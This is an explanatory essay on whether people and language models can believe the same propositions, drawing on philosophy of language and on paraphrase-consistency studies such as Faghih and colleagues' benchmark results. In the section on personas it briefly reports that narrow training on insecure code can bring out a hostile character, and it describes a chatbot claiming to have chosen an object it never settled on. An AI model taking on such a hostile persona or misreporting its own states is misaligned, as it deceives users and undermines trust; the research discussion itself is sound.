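Making propositions as fine-grained as possible would handle the O'Leary case, but it would make the theory useless for testing consistency. Any difference in answers could then count as a difference in content, so nobody would ever contradict themselves by accepting one sentence and rejecting another. It would also make shared belief rare, because every detail that separates O'Leary's two thoughts is another way two people's thoughts can differ.

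Suppose, using invented figures, that a thought has five parts and that Ann and Ben have an 80 per cent chance of conceiving of each part in the same way. If the parts are independent, the chance that they share the whole thought is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With only two parts, it would be 64 per cent. On the Russellian theory, their ways of conceiving of the parts don't matter, as long as they are thinking about the same objects and properties.

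Disagreement also becomes harder to explain. When the landlord denies that the pipes are lead, he is supposed to be rejecting the same thing that Ann accepts. If he thinks of them as the pipes he paid for and she thinks of them as the pipes under her sink, a strict Fregean must say that they have different thoughts in mind. Ann and the landlord can't both be right, because they are thinking about the same pipes, but explaining this requires appealing to the pipes themselves as well as the modes of presentation.

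Including words in propositions leads to the same problem. On one proposal, the object of belief is a sentence's words and grammatical structure, together with the things its parts stand for. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" then express different propositions, because the names are different words. But "Superman is strong" and the Spanish "Superman es fuerte" also express different propositions, so a faithful translation of a belief report might turn a truth into a falsehood.

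Ordinary judgments about whether two people "said the same thing" don't settle how finely to distinguish propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structured Propositions* gives the example of two people who say "I am hungry" at different times. A bystander may well judge that they said the same thing, although each spoke about himself and one could be right while the other was wrong. So people sometimes go by the words when they make these judgments, and at other times, as with Ann and Ben, they ignore the words altogether.

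The philosopher Peter Hanks holds that propositions are types of act, and he accepts types at many levels of detail. A broad one is the act of referring to Hillary Clinton in any way and predicating eloquence of her. A narrower one requires the speaker to use the name "Clinton", and a still narrower one also requires the speaker to think of her as a former first lady. All three are true if and only if Clinton is eloquent. Two people who think of her differently can share the broad proposition without sharing a narrow one. On this account, whether they believe the same thing depends on how narrowly their beliefs are described.

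## Can a language model believe the same thing as a person?

Suppose that Ann and a chatbot both produce the sentence "Lead is poisonous". They share a belief only if the chatbot's words have the same content as Ann's and the chatbot believes that content. Either condition can be met without the other. The sentences in a photocopied leaflet about water pipes still mean what their author meant, but the photocopier doesn't believe them. A cat that comes running at the sound of a can probably has beliefs, but it has no words for them.

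### The argument that outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what language models produce has no literal meaning, because an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and language models can't have those intentions.

To support the first premise, they imagine a woman named Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that the thing in the window is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false, so her intention seems to help settle which proposition she expressed, even when her audience would obviously interpret her differently.

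The same goes for "tall" (a five-year-old boy of 130 cm is tall for his age but short for a human being) and for "boot", which is footwear in Toronto but may be part of a car in London. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to every word. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and the same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them. Sita can do this without thinking about conventions. It is enough that she has a concept of the animal, that she associates it with the word "bat", and that it explains why she spoke.

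They base the second premise on how models process text. The model receives each token as a number, and tokens need not be meaningful units. "Bat" gets the same number whichever meaning the writer had in mind, and training adjusts the weights only to predict tokens better. They argue that a model's implicit beliefs, if it has any, are about which tokens tend to occur together.

The number for "bat", however, is only where the computation starts. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, repeatedly replaces each word's vector with a new one that depends on the surrounding text. After a few layers, "bat" has a different vector in a passage about caves than in one about cricket, and the difference affects whether the model goes on to write about wings or wickets. Hattiangadi and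 Schoubye use Sita's concept to explain what she says, and this difference at least partly explains what the model writes, though it may not amount to an intention.

They also have to explain why people learn so much from chatbots, and they say that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out Sita's sentence, a passer-by would automatically read it as English. Similarly, when a model answers "bat" to a question about flying mammals, the user takes the word to mean the animal because no other reading would answer the question. On this view, Ann can gain a true belief by reading a chatbot's reply, but she and the chatbot can't believe the same thing.

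### Borrowed words

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words refer because ours do. In a version of their example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved it. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him.

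Sceptics objected that models are exposed only to the forms of words, and that forms alone don't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have a history of use, which connects "Peano" to Peano for the model just as it does for Lucy.

Saul Kripke's account of borrowed names also requires the borrower to intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is therefore no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention would demand very little, perhaps no more than an intention to take part in the language, and they see no clear argument that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention can't determine which of the two meanings of "bat" is meant, or which of the millions of people called Muhammad. If a name referred to its main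 source in the training text, as a proposal by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggests, a chatbot that told a customer named Muhammad his credit score might be talking about a famous boxer. Often, though, the conversation can settle who is meant, as it would if the customer had just typed in his own name.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a word's meaning lies in its role in reasoning, so contact with the things it stands for isn't necessary. In the easiest case, a thinker means conjunction by "and" if she is disposed to infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* together with *B*, and each of them from "*A* and *B*". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical AND gate follows the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false. The rules define conjunction only if *A* and *B* already express propositions.

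Their objection shows that a pattern of inference can't by itself give content to a system that has none. It doesn't count against a mixed view, on which the community fixes what "lead" refers to and the model's reasoning makes it a competent user of the word. But inferential roles make beliefs harder to share. If the meaning of "lead" depends on every inference a thinker draws with it, then Ann, who has read a leaflet, and a model trained on thousands of toxicology papers mean different things by it. To explain how the two can agree or disagree about lead, a defender of inferential roles has to say which inferences matter to the word's meaning.

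Grindrod separates how a mental state gets its content from how a piece of language gets its meaning. A language exists before any particular speaker learns it, and he argues that a system can use its words meaningfully by relying on that existing practice, even if the system has no mental states with content. If he is right, a chatbot's sentence can express the same thing as Ann's even if the chatbot believes nothing.

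### New names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin by defending the idea that models merely pass on human meaning. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because of its causal link to what the biographer wrote, which they call derivative reference. New sentences can have derivative meaning too. For example, a program might take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap the name for another from its files. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because both the words and the structure come from meaningful text. If a program picked words at random, its output would be meaningless, even if it happened to look like a true sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think language models resemble the name-swapping program, since they produce intelligible output from intelligible training text and would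 produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

This explanation doesn't work for names that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there calls him that. In their other case, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

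If this reference is real but still derivative, some human intention must supply it, and Lederman and Mahowald go through the candidates:

- **People who rate the model's answers during training.** They shape its behaviour, but a model without that training could probably do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** They may have wanted a chatbot whose words refer. But another team could build the same model just to measure the probabilities of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first team's copy referred to Robespierre.
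- **The user.** Whoever typed the request may intend the new name to stand for the person described, but a random text generator could produce the same request by chance.
- **The reader.** Readers can interpret the name, but they can also interpret shapes that the wind has made in the sand.

On the standard theory, a speaker introduces a name by intending to use it for something. So either models have intentions, or the theory of naming needs revising, or "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald take the case as some evidence that models have intentions. The evidence is modest, because normally a user has asked for the name, and the user's intentions might explain why it refers. To rule this out, they rely on an intuition about a prompt that nobody wrote, which many people won't firmly share. The picture is the better example, because the user's intentions don't explain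 how a model keeps applying its new names to the right parts of its own drawing.

### Twin Earth

Even if a model's words have content, that content might differ from the content of Ann's words. In 1975 Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that nobody could tell from H₂O without a laboratory. Ann has a twin there, and both say "There is water in the pipes". Ann's word "water" refers to H₂O and her twin's refers to XYZ. If someone secretly filled Ann's pipes with XYZ, her belief would become false, while her twin's belief is true because her word refers to the XYZ in her pipes. They therefore believe different propositions, though neither could discover the difference by introspection.

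Content that depends on the environment in this way is wide content. Narrow content depends only on the thinker's internal states, so Ann and her twin share it. Roughly, each believes that the pipes contain the clear liquid that people around here drink and wash in.

If people on Twin Earth had written exactly the same texts as we have, a language model trained on them in the same way as ours would have the same weights and give the same replies. On the wide view, our model's replies would still be about H₂O and the twin's about XYZ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case against Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the syntax of English but very different meanings, and whose writings have the same statistics as ours. A model trained on those writings would have the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to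 statistics and not to intelligibility. But Twin Earth shows that Ann's brain doesn't determine what her words mean either, and we don't conclude that her words are meaningless. Ann does still differ from a text-trained model, because she drinks water and the model has only the writings of people who do.

| Pair | Wide content of "water" | Narrow content of "water" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and her twin | Different | Same |
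| Our model and its twin | Different | Same |
| Ann and our model | Same, if the model's word inherits its reference | Probably different, since Ann also knows water by sight and taste |

Chalmers describes three ways to interpret AI systems if content depends on the environment. Interpreters can include facts about the environment in their evidence, though it isn't obvious how to specify those facts and some may be unknown. They can restrict themselves to narrow content, which he thinks may be enough for many purposes. Or they can use environmental facts where they have them and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

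We need the environmental facts to tell whether Ann and a model agree, because they can agree only if their words refer to the same liquid. Narrow content is enough to predict the model's next reply, since the twin models give the same replies.

### Does anything hold the attitude?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they are disposed to act on them. They draw on several philosophical theories of representation. According to some, a state represents whatever it carries information about, and according to others, it represents what normally causes it or what it has the function of tracking. They argue that language models have states of these kinds. One well-known example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the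 network's activations, and when they altered those activations, its moves changed to suit the altered position.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more tentative about action. Beliefs and desires should together explain what an agent does, so a model's outputs would have to be stable enough to count as pursuing goals. They found models' behaviour in games suggestive but "not decisive".

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so they don't require internal representations. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation is accurate, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to use. An apple's "desire" to fall is easy to cite, but it doesn't predict when the apple will fall. By contrast, if a user mentions that Lu is a professor of French history, a model will say that Lu does research, teaches students and reads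 French. Someone could in principle predict these statements from the weights, but it is much easier to assume that the model believes what the user said.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well such predictions work. They gave models cases that turned on an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about how probable the fact was and thirteen that called for a decision. They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For decision *j* they assumed that

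logit Pr(yes to *j* | *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0,

where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The constants α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* belong to the question and stay the same for every patient. So if the model systematically treats two patients differently, the formula can explain it only by a difference in *z*.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also responded differently to equivalent instructions, such as to act when the probability exceeds one in three, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to take a bet at two to one. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

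These results are good evidence that capable models have something that works like a credence, at least in one-off decisions. They are weaker evidence about content, because the experimenters chose the proposition in advance and inferred only how strongly the model seemed to believe it.

Whether something that works like a credence is a real one depends on the theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are systems built around a language model, can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. Psychofunctionalists may disagree, because they define belief by the internal organisation that psychology finds in humans, and language agents are organised very differently.

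Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and react as a believer typically does. Some of these reactions are feelings, such as surprise on learning that the belief is false, and it is unclear whether a language model feels anything. He has therefore proposed a modified concept, "belief\*", which Chalmers describes as a way to sidestep questions about consciousness. Schwitzgebel also allows for "in-between" cases, where someone has only some of the relevant dispositions. A model that says lead is poisonous and then recommends lead solder for a drinking-water pipe would be an in-between case. We could fully describe its dispositions without answering yes or no to whether it believes that lead is poisonous.

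In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are, and recommended that we keep reminding ourselves how they work. A person who believes that her pipes are lead can check by scratching one and looking. A bare language model can't check anything against the world like this, though Shanahan accepted that "believes" becomes more apt when a model is part of a larger system with tools or a robot body. His caution therefore applies less to many current systems. For example, a coding agent that expects a file in one folder, gets an error and searches elsewhere has corrected itself by checking the computer's actual state.

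In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions, and the user eventually gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The chatbot spoke as if it had an object in mind, but it had never settled on one. Such cases show that a fluent report of a mental state can be part of the performance, but not that every statement is. By contrast, "Lead is poisonous" comes back however often the user regenerates the reply, and the model can use it to give sensible advice about plumbing.

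Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats chatbots' outputs as literally meaningless and our conversations with them as make-believe. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears can discover a "bear" behind the hedge, because the real stumps determine what is true in the game. Users can likewise learn about the world from what a chatbot "says", much as they learn from a scientific instrument. This explains why pretending can be useful, but if the pretence predicts a model's decisions as well as Smolin and Wilder's degrees of belief do, the fictionalist needs a reason for calling it pretence, and that reason can't apply equally to people.

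In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new term, which leaves open whether such a system has beliefs. Ann also has a quasi-belief that lead is poisonous, so she and a model can share that quasi-belief even if only Ann has a belief.

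Quasi-beliefs still require a core of consistent behaviour, so a model may lack them on topics where its answers are erratic. The term is meant to leave open whether models have real beliefs. Someone who says that models have "only" quasi-beliefs is misusing it to deny that they do, and would need an argument for that.

### Weights, character or conversation

The sentence "ChatGPT believes that lead is poisonous" doesn't make clear what "ChatGPT" refers to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates. One is the model, the function that the architecture and weights define. Chalmers objects that this function is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. A piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers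 in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once.

Another candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model running in a single conversation, regardless of which hardware it runs on. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if a company switches models partway through a conversation, because the new virtual instance takes over the conversation from the old one.

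Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasts long enough to be the speaker in a conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models also store internal vectors for earlier words and use them later. They took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had come to talk like a conscious being, and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they slightly altered the stored vectors for its earlier replies, without changing the text, it called itself a "language model" every time. This shows that the stored vectors affect how the model describes itself. Birch could still answer that the original vectors follow from the weights and the transcript, so they only repeat the same record in another form.

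The believer could also be a character, or persona. Developers train chatbots to behave as a helpful assistant, and this character appears across conversations. Further training on something as narrow as insecure code can bring out a hostile character with equally recognisable traits. On Beckmann and Butlin's instance-persona view, the believer is the part of one conversation in which a single character is active. On their model-persona view, the believer is the machinery in a model that produces the character, wherever it appears. Roles that a model plays on request don't count. Research they cite found that a model playing a historical figure keeps most of its internal representation of what is true.

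Suppose that a chatbot tells Ann that her tap water is safe after the tap has run for a minute, and in another conversation tells her landlord that it still isn't safe by then. If the weights are the believer, one believer holds two contradictory beliefs. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree, but neither is inconsistent. In the table's first case, the helpful assistant is active in both conversations. The table also covers changes of answer within one conversation.

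| The believer is | Two conversations conflict | The answer changes with the character | The answer changes with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer, inconsistent | One believer, inconsistent | Two believers, disagreeing |
| The virtual instance | Two believers, disagreeing | One believer, changing its mind | Two believers, disagreeing |
| The thread | Two believers, disagreeing | One believer, changing its mind | One believer, changing its mind |
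| The character in one conversation | Two believers, disagreeing | Two believers, disagreeing | Two believers, disagreeing |
| The character across conversations | One believer, inconsistent | Two believers, disagreeing | Two believers, disagreeing |

Smolin and Wilder measured how far two runs of the same model drift apart. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked five times for a probability. The share of the variation that came from the reasoning was

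variance between pieces of reasoning / total variance for the case ≈ 0.5.

About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. Answers that followed one line of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. The model's weights seem to give all its conversations some shared beliefs, and each conversation adds others.

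What counts as the believer also affects how to test for consistency. If each conversation is a separate believer, researchers who ask each version of a question in a fresh conversation are measuring agreement among many similar believers. To test whether one believer contradicts itself, they would have to ask two versions in the same conversation. But then the model's first answer becomes part of its input, and its second answer may simply match the first.

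### "I am a language model"

"Snow is white" expresses the same proposition whether a person or a language model believes it, but sentences with "I" do not. John Perry explained what is special about them in 1979 with a story. He was following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round. He then realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to deal with it.

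Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. He could even have seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself and thought "He is making a mess". Neither thought would have made him look in his own cart, but "I am making a mess" did. Replacing "I" with a name or description wouldn't explain why he looked unless he also believed that *he* was the person it picked out. Perry therefore called "I" an essential indexical, where an indexical is a word whose reference depends on who uses it, or when or where.

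The same gap could exist in a language model. Suppose a model called Larkspur has learned from its training text that Larkspur's knowledge ends in June. It may answer questions about Larkspur correctly and still present June's news as current, because nothing has led it to connect the name with "I". The developer could make that connection with the instruction "You are Larkspur".

On the Russellian theory, when a chatbot *c* produces "I am a language model", the sentence expresses

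⟨*c*, *being a language model*⟩.

When a chatbot *c* produces the sentence "I am a language model", it expresses the proposition ⟨*c*, *being a language model*⟩. Ann, who is typing to *c*, can believe this proposition too, by thinking "You are a language model". If she thought "I am a language model", she would be thinking something false about herself. If another chatbot *d* produces that sentence, it expresses a different proposition, ⟨*d*, *being a language model*⟩. If *c* and *d* have beliefs at all, *c* would believe the same proposition as Ann, but in a different way. Its way of believing would match *d*'s, even though *d* would believe a different proposition. All three could believe that snow is white and express it in the same words.

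David Lewis proposed instead that the object of such a belief is a property that the believer attributes to itself. On his view, *c* and *d* do believe the same thing, and Ann doesn't believe it because she doesn't take herself to be a language model. But the property of being a language model isn't true or false, so the object of the chatbots' shared belief isn't a proposition in the usual sense.

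Mandelkern and Linzen's argument also helps less with "I" than with "Peano". The community has already settled whom "Peano" refers to, so a model can borrow the reference along with the name. For "I", the community supplies only the rule that it refers to the speaker, and applying this rule requires knowing what the speaker is. Beckmann and Butlin mention Shanahan's suggestion that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with context. If it refers to the model, "I am a language model" is plainly true. If it refers to a thread, the sentence is strictly false, since a thread runs on a language model and may even run on several in turn. In that case, if one model produced the sentence in a thousand conversations, it would express a thousand different propositions, each about a different thread.

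## Does rewording a question change what a model says is true?

Someone who believes that lead is poisonous will say so whether asked "Is lead poisonous?" or "Can lead poison people?" If belief is an attitude to a proposition, new wording shouldn't change the answer as long as the proposition stays the same. Researchers test whether language models are this consistent by asking each question in several wordings.

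### From filled-in blanks to a mark of belief

The test took its standard form from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021). The study used BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. A consistent model should complete "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___" with the same network, whether or not it is the right one. The test set had 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where someone was born. A model's score was the share of pairs of patterns for the same relation that it completed in the same way. The larger version of BERT scored 61.1 per cent, even though it only had to choose from a list of suitable answers. Later that year, Peter Hase and colleagues adopted the score as a measure of belief in *Methods for Detecting, Updating, and Visualizing Model Beliefs* (2021). They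 also measured how often a model that accepts one statement accepts what follows from it. Models with about 100 million parameters scored under 70 per cent on paraphrases.

### Thirteen models and four sets of questions

Models that answer freely are harder to test, because a reply can be a sentence, a calculation or a refusal. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 of them. Four were OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini). The other nine were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from four benchmarks:

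- SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts (1,129 questions)
- TruthfulQA, where popular misconceptions suggest wrong answers (511 questions)
- GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems (989 questions)
- MATH-500, which has harder mathematics (152 questions)

They used deterministic decoding, where the program always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling. The same prompt then gets the same reply each time, so a different reply must come from the different wording.

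GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rewordings, each time with a hint such as to reorder the clauses, switch from active to passive or adopt a polite tone. Faghih and colleagues then discarded any rewording that shared 80 per cent or more of its words with the original question. They kept a remaining rewording only if GPT-4.1 mini judged that it and the original were interchangeable and carried the same assumptions, and a smaller model trained to recognise entailment found that each entailed the other. On GSM8K, an average of about eight rewordings per question survived. Five people checked some 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark.

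Four models graded every reply to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three of them agreed. For mathematics, comparing the final answers was enough, with 0.25 and 1/4 treated as the same number.

### One question in five wordings

Suppose that Ann's town banned new lead pipes in 1986, and that a model gives these replies (the example is invented):

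| Wording | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "In what year did the town ban new lead pipes?" (the original) | 1986 | Correct |
| "When did the town ban new lead pipes?" | 1984 | Incorrect |
| "The town banned new lead pipes in which year?" | 1978 | Incorrect |
| "Since what year has the town prohibited new lead pipes?" | 1991 | Incorrect |
| "Could you tell me the year of the town's ban on new lead pipes?" | "I don't know" | Not attempted |

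An ordinary benchmark uses only the first row and gives the model full marks, but the model's average accuracy over the five wordings is 1/5. The other measures work as follows.

| Measure | When a question counts | Does this one count? |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | The original's label differs from the most common label | Yes: "correct" against "incorrect" |
| Conflicting sets | The wordings receive at least two different labels | Yes: they receive three |
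| Correct on any wording | At least one reply is correct | Yes |
| Correct on every wording | All replies are correct | No |

Faghih and colleagues also calculate the chance that two wordings, drawn at random with replacement, receive different labels. Here one reply in five is correct, three are incorrect and one is not attempted, so the chance is

1 − (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.56.

### Steady averages and changing answers

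Average accuracy hardly depends on the wording. For most models and benchmarks it moved by between 0 and 5 percentage points, and the largest change was 7.3. Yet the label of the original question differed from the most common label for up to 23 per cent of questions, and up to 47 per cent of the sets contained conflicting labels. Both of these maxima come from small Qwen 3 models. The figures for GPT-4.1 and the largest Qwen 3 model, in per cent, are lower but far from zero:

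| Benchmark | GPT-4.1: mismatch | GPT-4.1: conflicting sets | Qwen 3 32B: mismatch | Qwen 3 32B: conflicting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13.9 | 29.7 | 15.0 | 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.1 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 25.8 |
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 15.1 | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| MATH-500 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 12.3 |

The averages stay level because gains and losses cancel out. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 1.7B answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in their original wording. When its answer was instead taken to be its most common label across wordings, it lost 22 of those and gained 22 others, so its accuracy didn't change. The gains also count against a popular explanation of such instability, that models have memorised the benchmarks in their published wording. Memorisation could explain why rewording loses correct answers, but not why it produces new ones.

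GPT-4.1 answered 38.3 per cent of the SimpleQA questions correctly in the original wording, 49.2 per cent in at least one wording and 25.0 per cent in every wording. Faghih and colleagues treat the share answered correctly in at least one wording as an estimate of how much a model knows, including what it can't reliably retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely, since a model that didn't know the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from.

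That argument is weaker for a question about a year or a well-known person, where a model may have only a few plausible candidates. The figure also depends on the number of wordings. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others, it would have a 1 − 0.9⁹ chance, or about 61 per cent, of being right on at least one of nine. A model with a 90 per cent chance on each would get all nine right only 39 per cent of the time. Adding wordings therefore widens the gap between being right on any wording and being right on every wording, even if the model stays the same.

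Faghih and colleagues tried to recover the missing knowledge by having models write several rewordings of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5 went from answering 9.2 per cent of questions correctly to 12.3 per cent, but its incorrect answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19 to 15 per cent, so the rewording mostly led it to attempt more questions. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent, with almost no increase in incorrect ones.

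Larger models were generally more consistent, though more so in mathematics than on obscure facts. Within the Qwen 3 family, the mismatch rate on MATH-500 fell from 23 per cent for the smallest model to 6 per cent for the largest, but the largest model's rate on SimpleQA was still 15 per cent. Letting models reason at length before they answered also helped on average, but not in every case. With reasoning, the mismatch rate of Qwen 3 32B fell from 6.2 to 2.1 per cent on MATH-500 but rose from 15.0 to 20.5 per cent on SimpleQA. A likely reason is that reasoning can help a model solve an equation but can't supply a date it never learned.

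### What the labels miss

The three labels are a poor guide to whether a model's answers contradict each other, which matters for a question about belief. The five replies about lead pipes form ten pairs. Three count as agreement because both replies are incorrect, although the town can't have introduced its ban in both 1984 and 1978. Four count as a change because one reply is "I don't know", although a model that declines to answer hasn't denied anything. Only the remaining three, which each pair 1986 with a wrong year, are contradictions that also count as changes.

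This effect is large in Faghih and colleagues' results. GPT-4.1's label changed on 145 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions, and 54 of these changes were between incorrect and not attempted. For Qwen 3 1.7B, 47 per cent of the SimpleQA sets had conflicting labels, but only 2.4 per cent contained a correct answer under any wording, so nearly all of its conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer. Such a change matters to a user, but the model has not accepted a proposition in one wording and rejected it in another.

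Scoring answers only as right or wrong also makes some models look more consistent than they are. GPT-4.1 mini had a mismatch rate of 7 per cent on SimpleQA, half that of the larger GPT-4.1. But it answered 80 per cent of the questions incorrectly, and two different wrong answers to the same question counted as a match. For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with each wrong number as a separate answer. The chance that two wordings would disagree on MATH-500 rose from 0.11 to 0.45 for Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1. The right-or-wrong labels had missed most of the weaker model's disagreement. The comparison covered only mathematics, so it is unclear how much disagreement the labels miss on factual questions.

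The older test was better in this respect. Elazar and colleagues compared the answers directly, and didn't count a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces. They also excluded relations with several right answers from the consistency score. A model can say that Greece borders Albania, and later that it borders Bulgaria, without contradicting itself.

Deterministic decoding can also turn a small change in probability into a different answer. Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 0.51 and 1984 a probability of 0.49, and a new wording reverses the two. The reply changes from 1986 to 1984, although each probability has moved by only two percentage points. If these probabilities were credences, we would say that the model was undecided both times, not that it had changed its mind.

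### When two questions count as the same

A changed answer counts against a model only if the two wordings express the same question. Faghih and colleagues' last filter requires mutual entailment, which is also the possible-worlds theory's test for whether two statements express one proposition. Entailment is usually defined for statements, but we can say that one question entails another if every complete answer to the first also settles the second. This standard of sameness is coarse-grained. A perfect test for mutual entailment would pass "Is Hesperus bright?" and "Is Phosphorus bright?", although O'Leary can reasonably answer them differently.

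This matters little here because the other steps are stricter. GPT-4.1 mini had to confirm that the two questions had the same assumptions, and the hints suggested changing the syntax and tone and using "safe synonyms", not different names. Most of the pairs should therefore resemble an active sentence and its passive form, which are a valid test whichever theory of content is right.

A more practical problem is that sameness of meaning often depends on context. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, criticises treating paraphrase as a yes-or-no matter. "We met at the club" is a paraphrase of "We met at the nightclub" only if the club is a nightclub. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" convey much the same thing to someone who knows the speaker's only dog, but a strict test of mutual entailment would reject the pair, because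 a dog need not be a chihuahua. Sameness of meaning is also a matter of degree, but Faghih and colleagues reduce the entailment model's score to a pass or a fail with a cut-off of 0.75.

A few bad rewordings can also do a lot of damage. On GSM8K, people agreed with the filters on 92.4 per cent of pairs. If the other 7.6 per cent were all faulty rewordings, spread evenly over sets of eight, the share of sets with at least one would be

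1 − 0.924⁸ ≈ 0.47.

One faulty rewording is enough to produce conflicting labels within a set, though it will rarely change the most common label. Strong models' results on GSM8K fit this explanation. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 32B each lost between four and six points of average accuracy when the wording changed, but at most two points when the most common label was taken as the answer. Some rewordings may have garbled a number or dropped a condition, or the models may have been more familiar with the original wording.

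Faghih and colleagues checked this by requiring a second model to approve every rewording. Agreement with people on GSM8K rose to about 98 per cent. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, but rose slightly, from 17.7 to 18.8 per cent, for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Faulty rewordings may therefore explain a third to a half of the two strong models' changes on arithmetic problems, but they explain almost none of the weak model's.

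### A neutral sentence instead of a new wording

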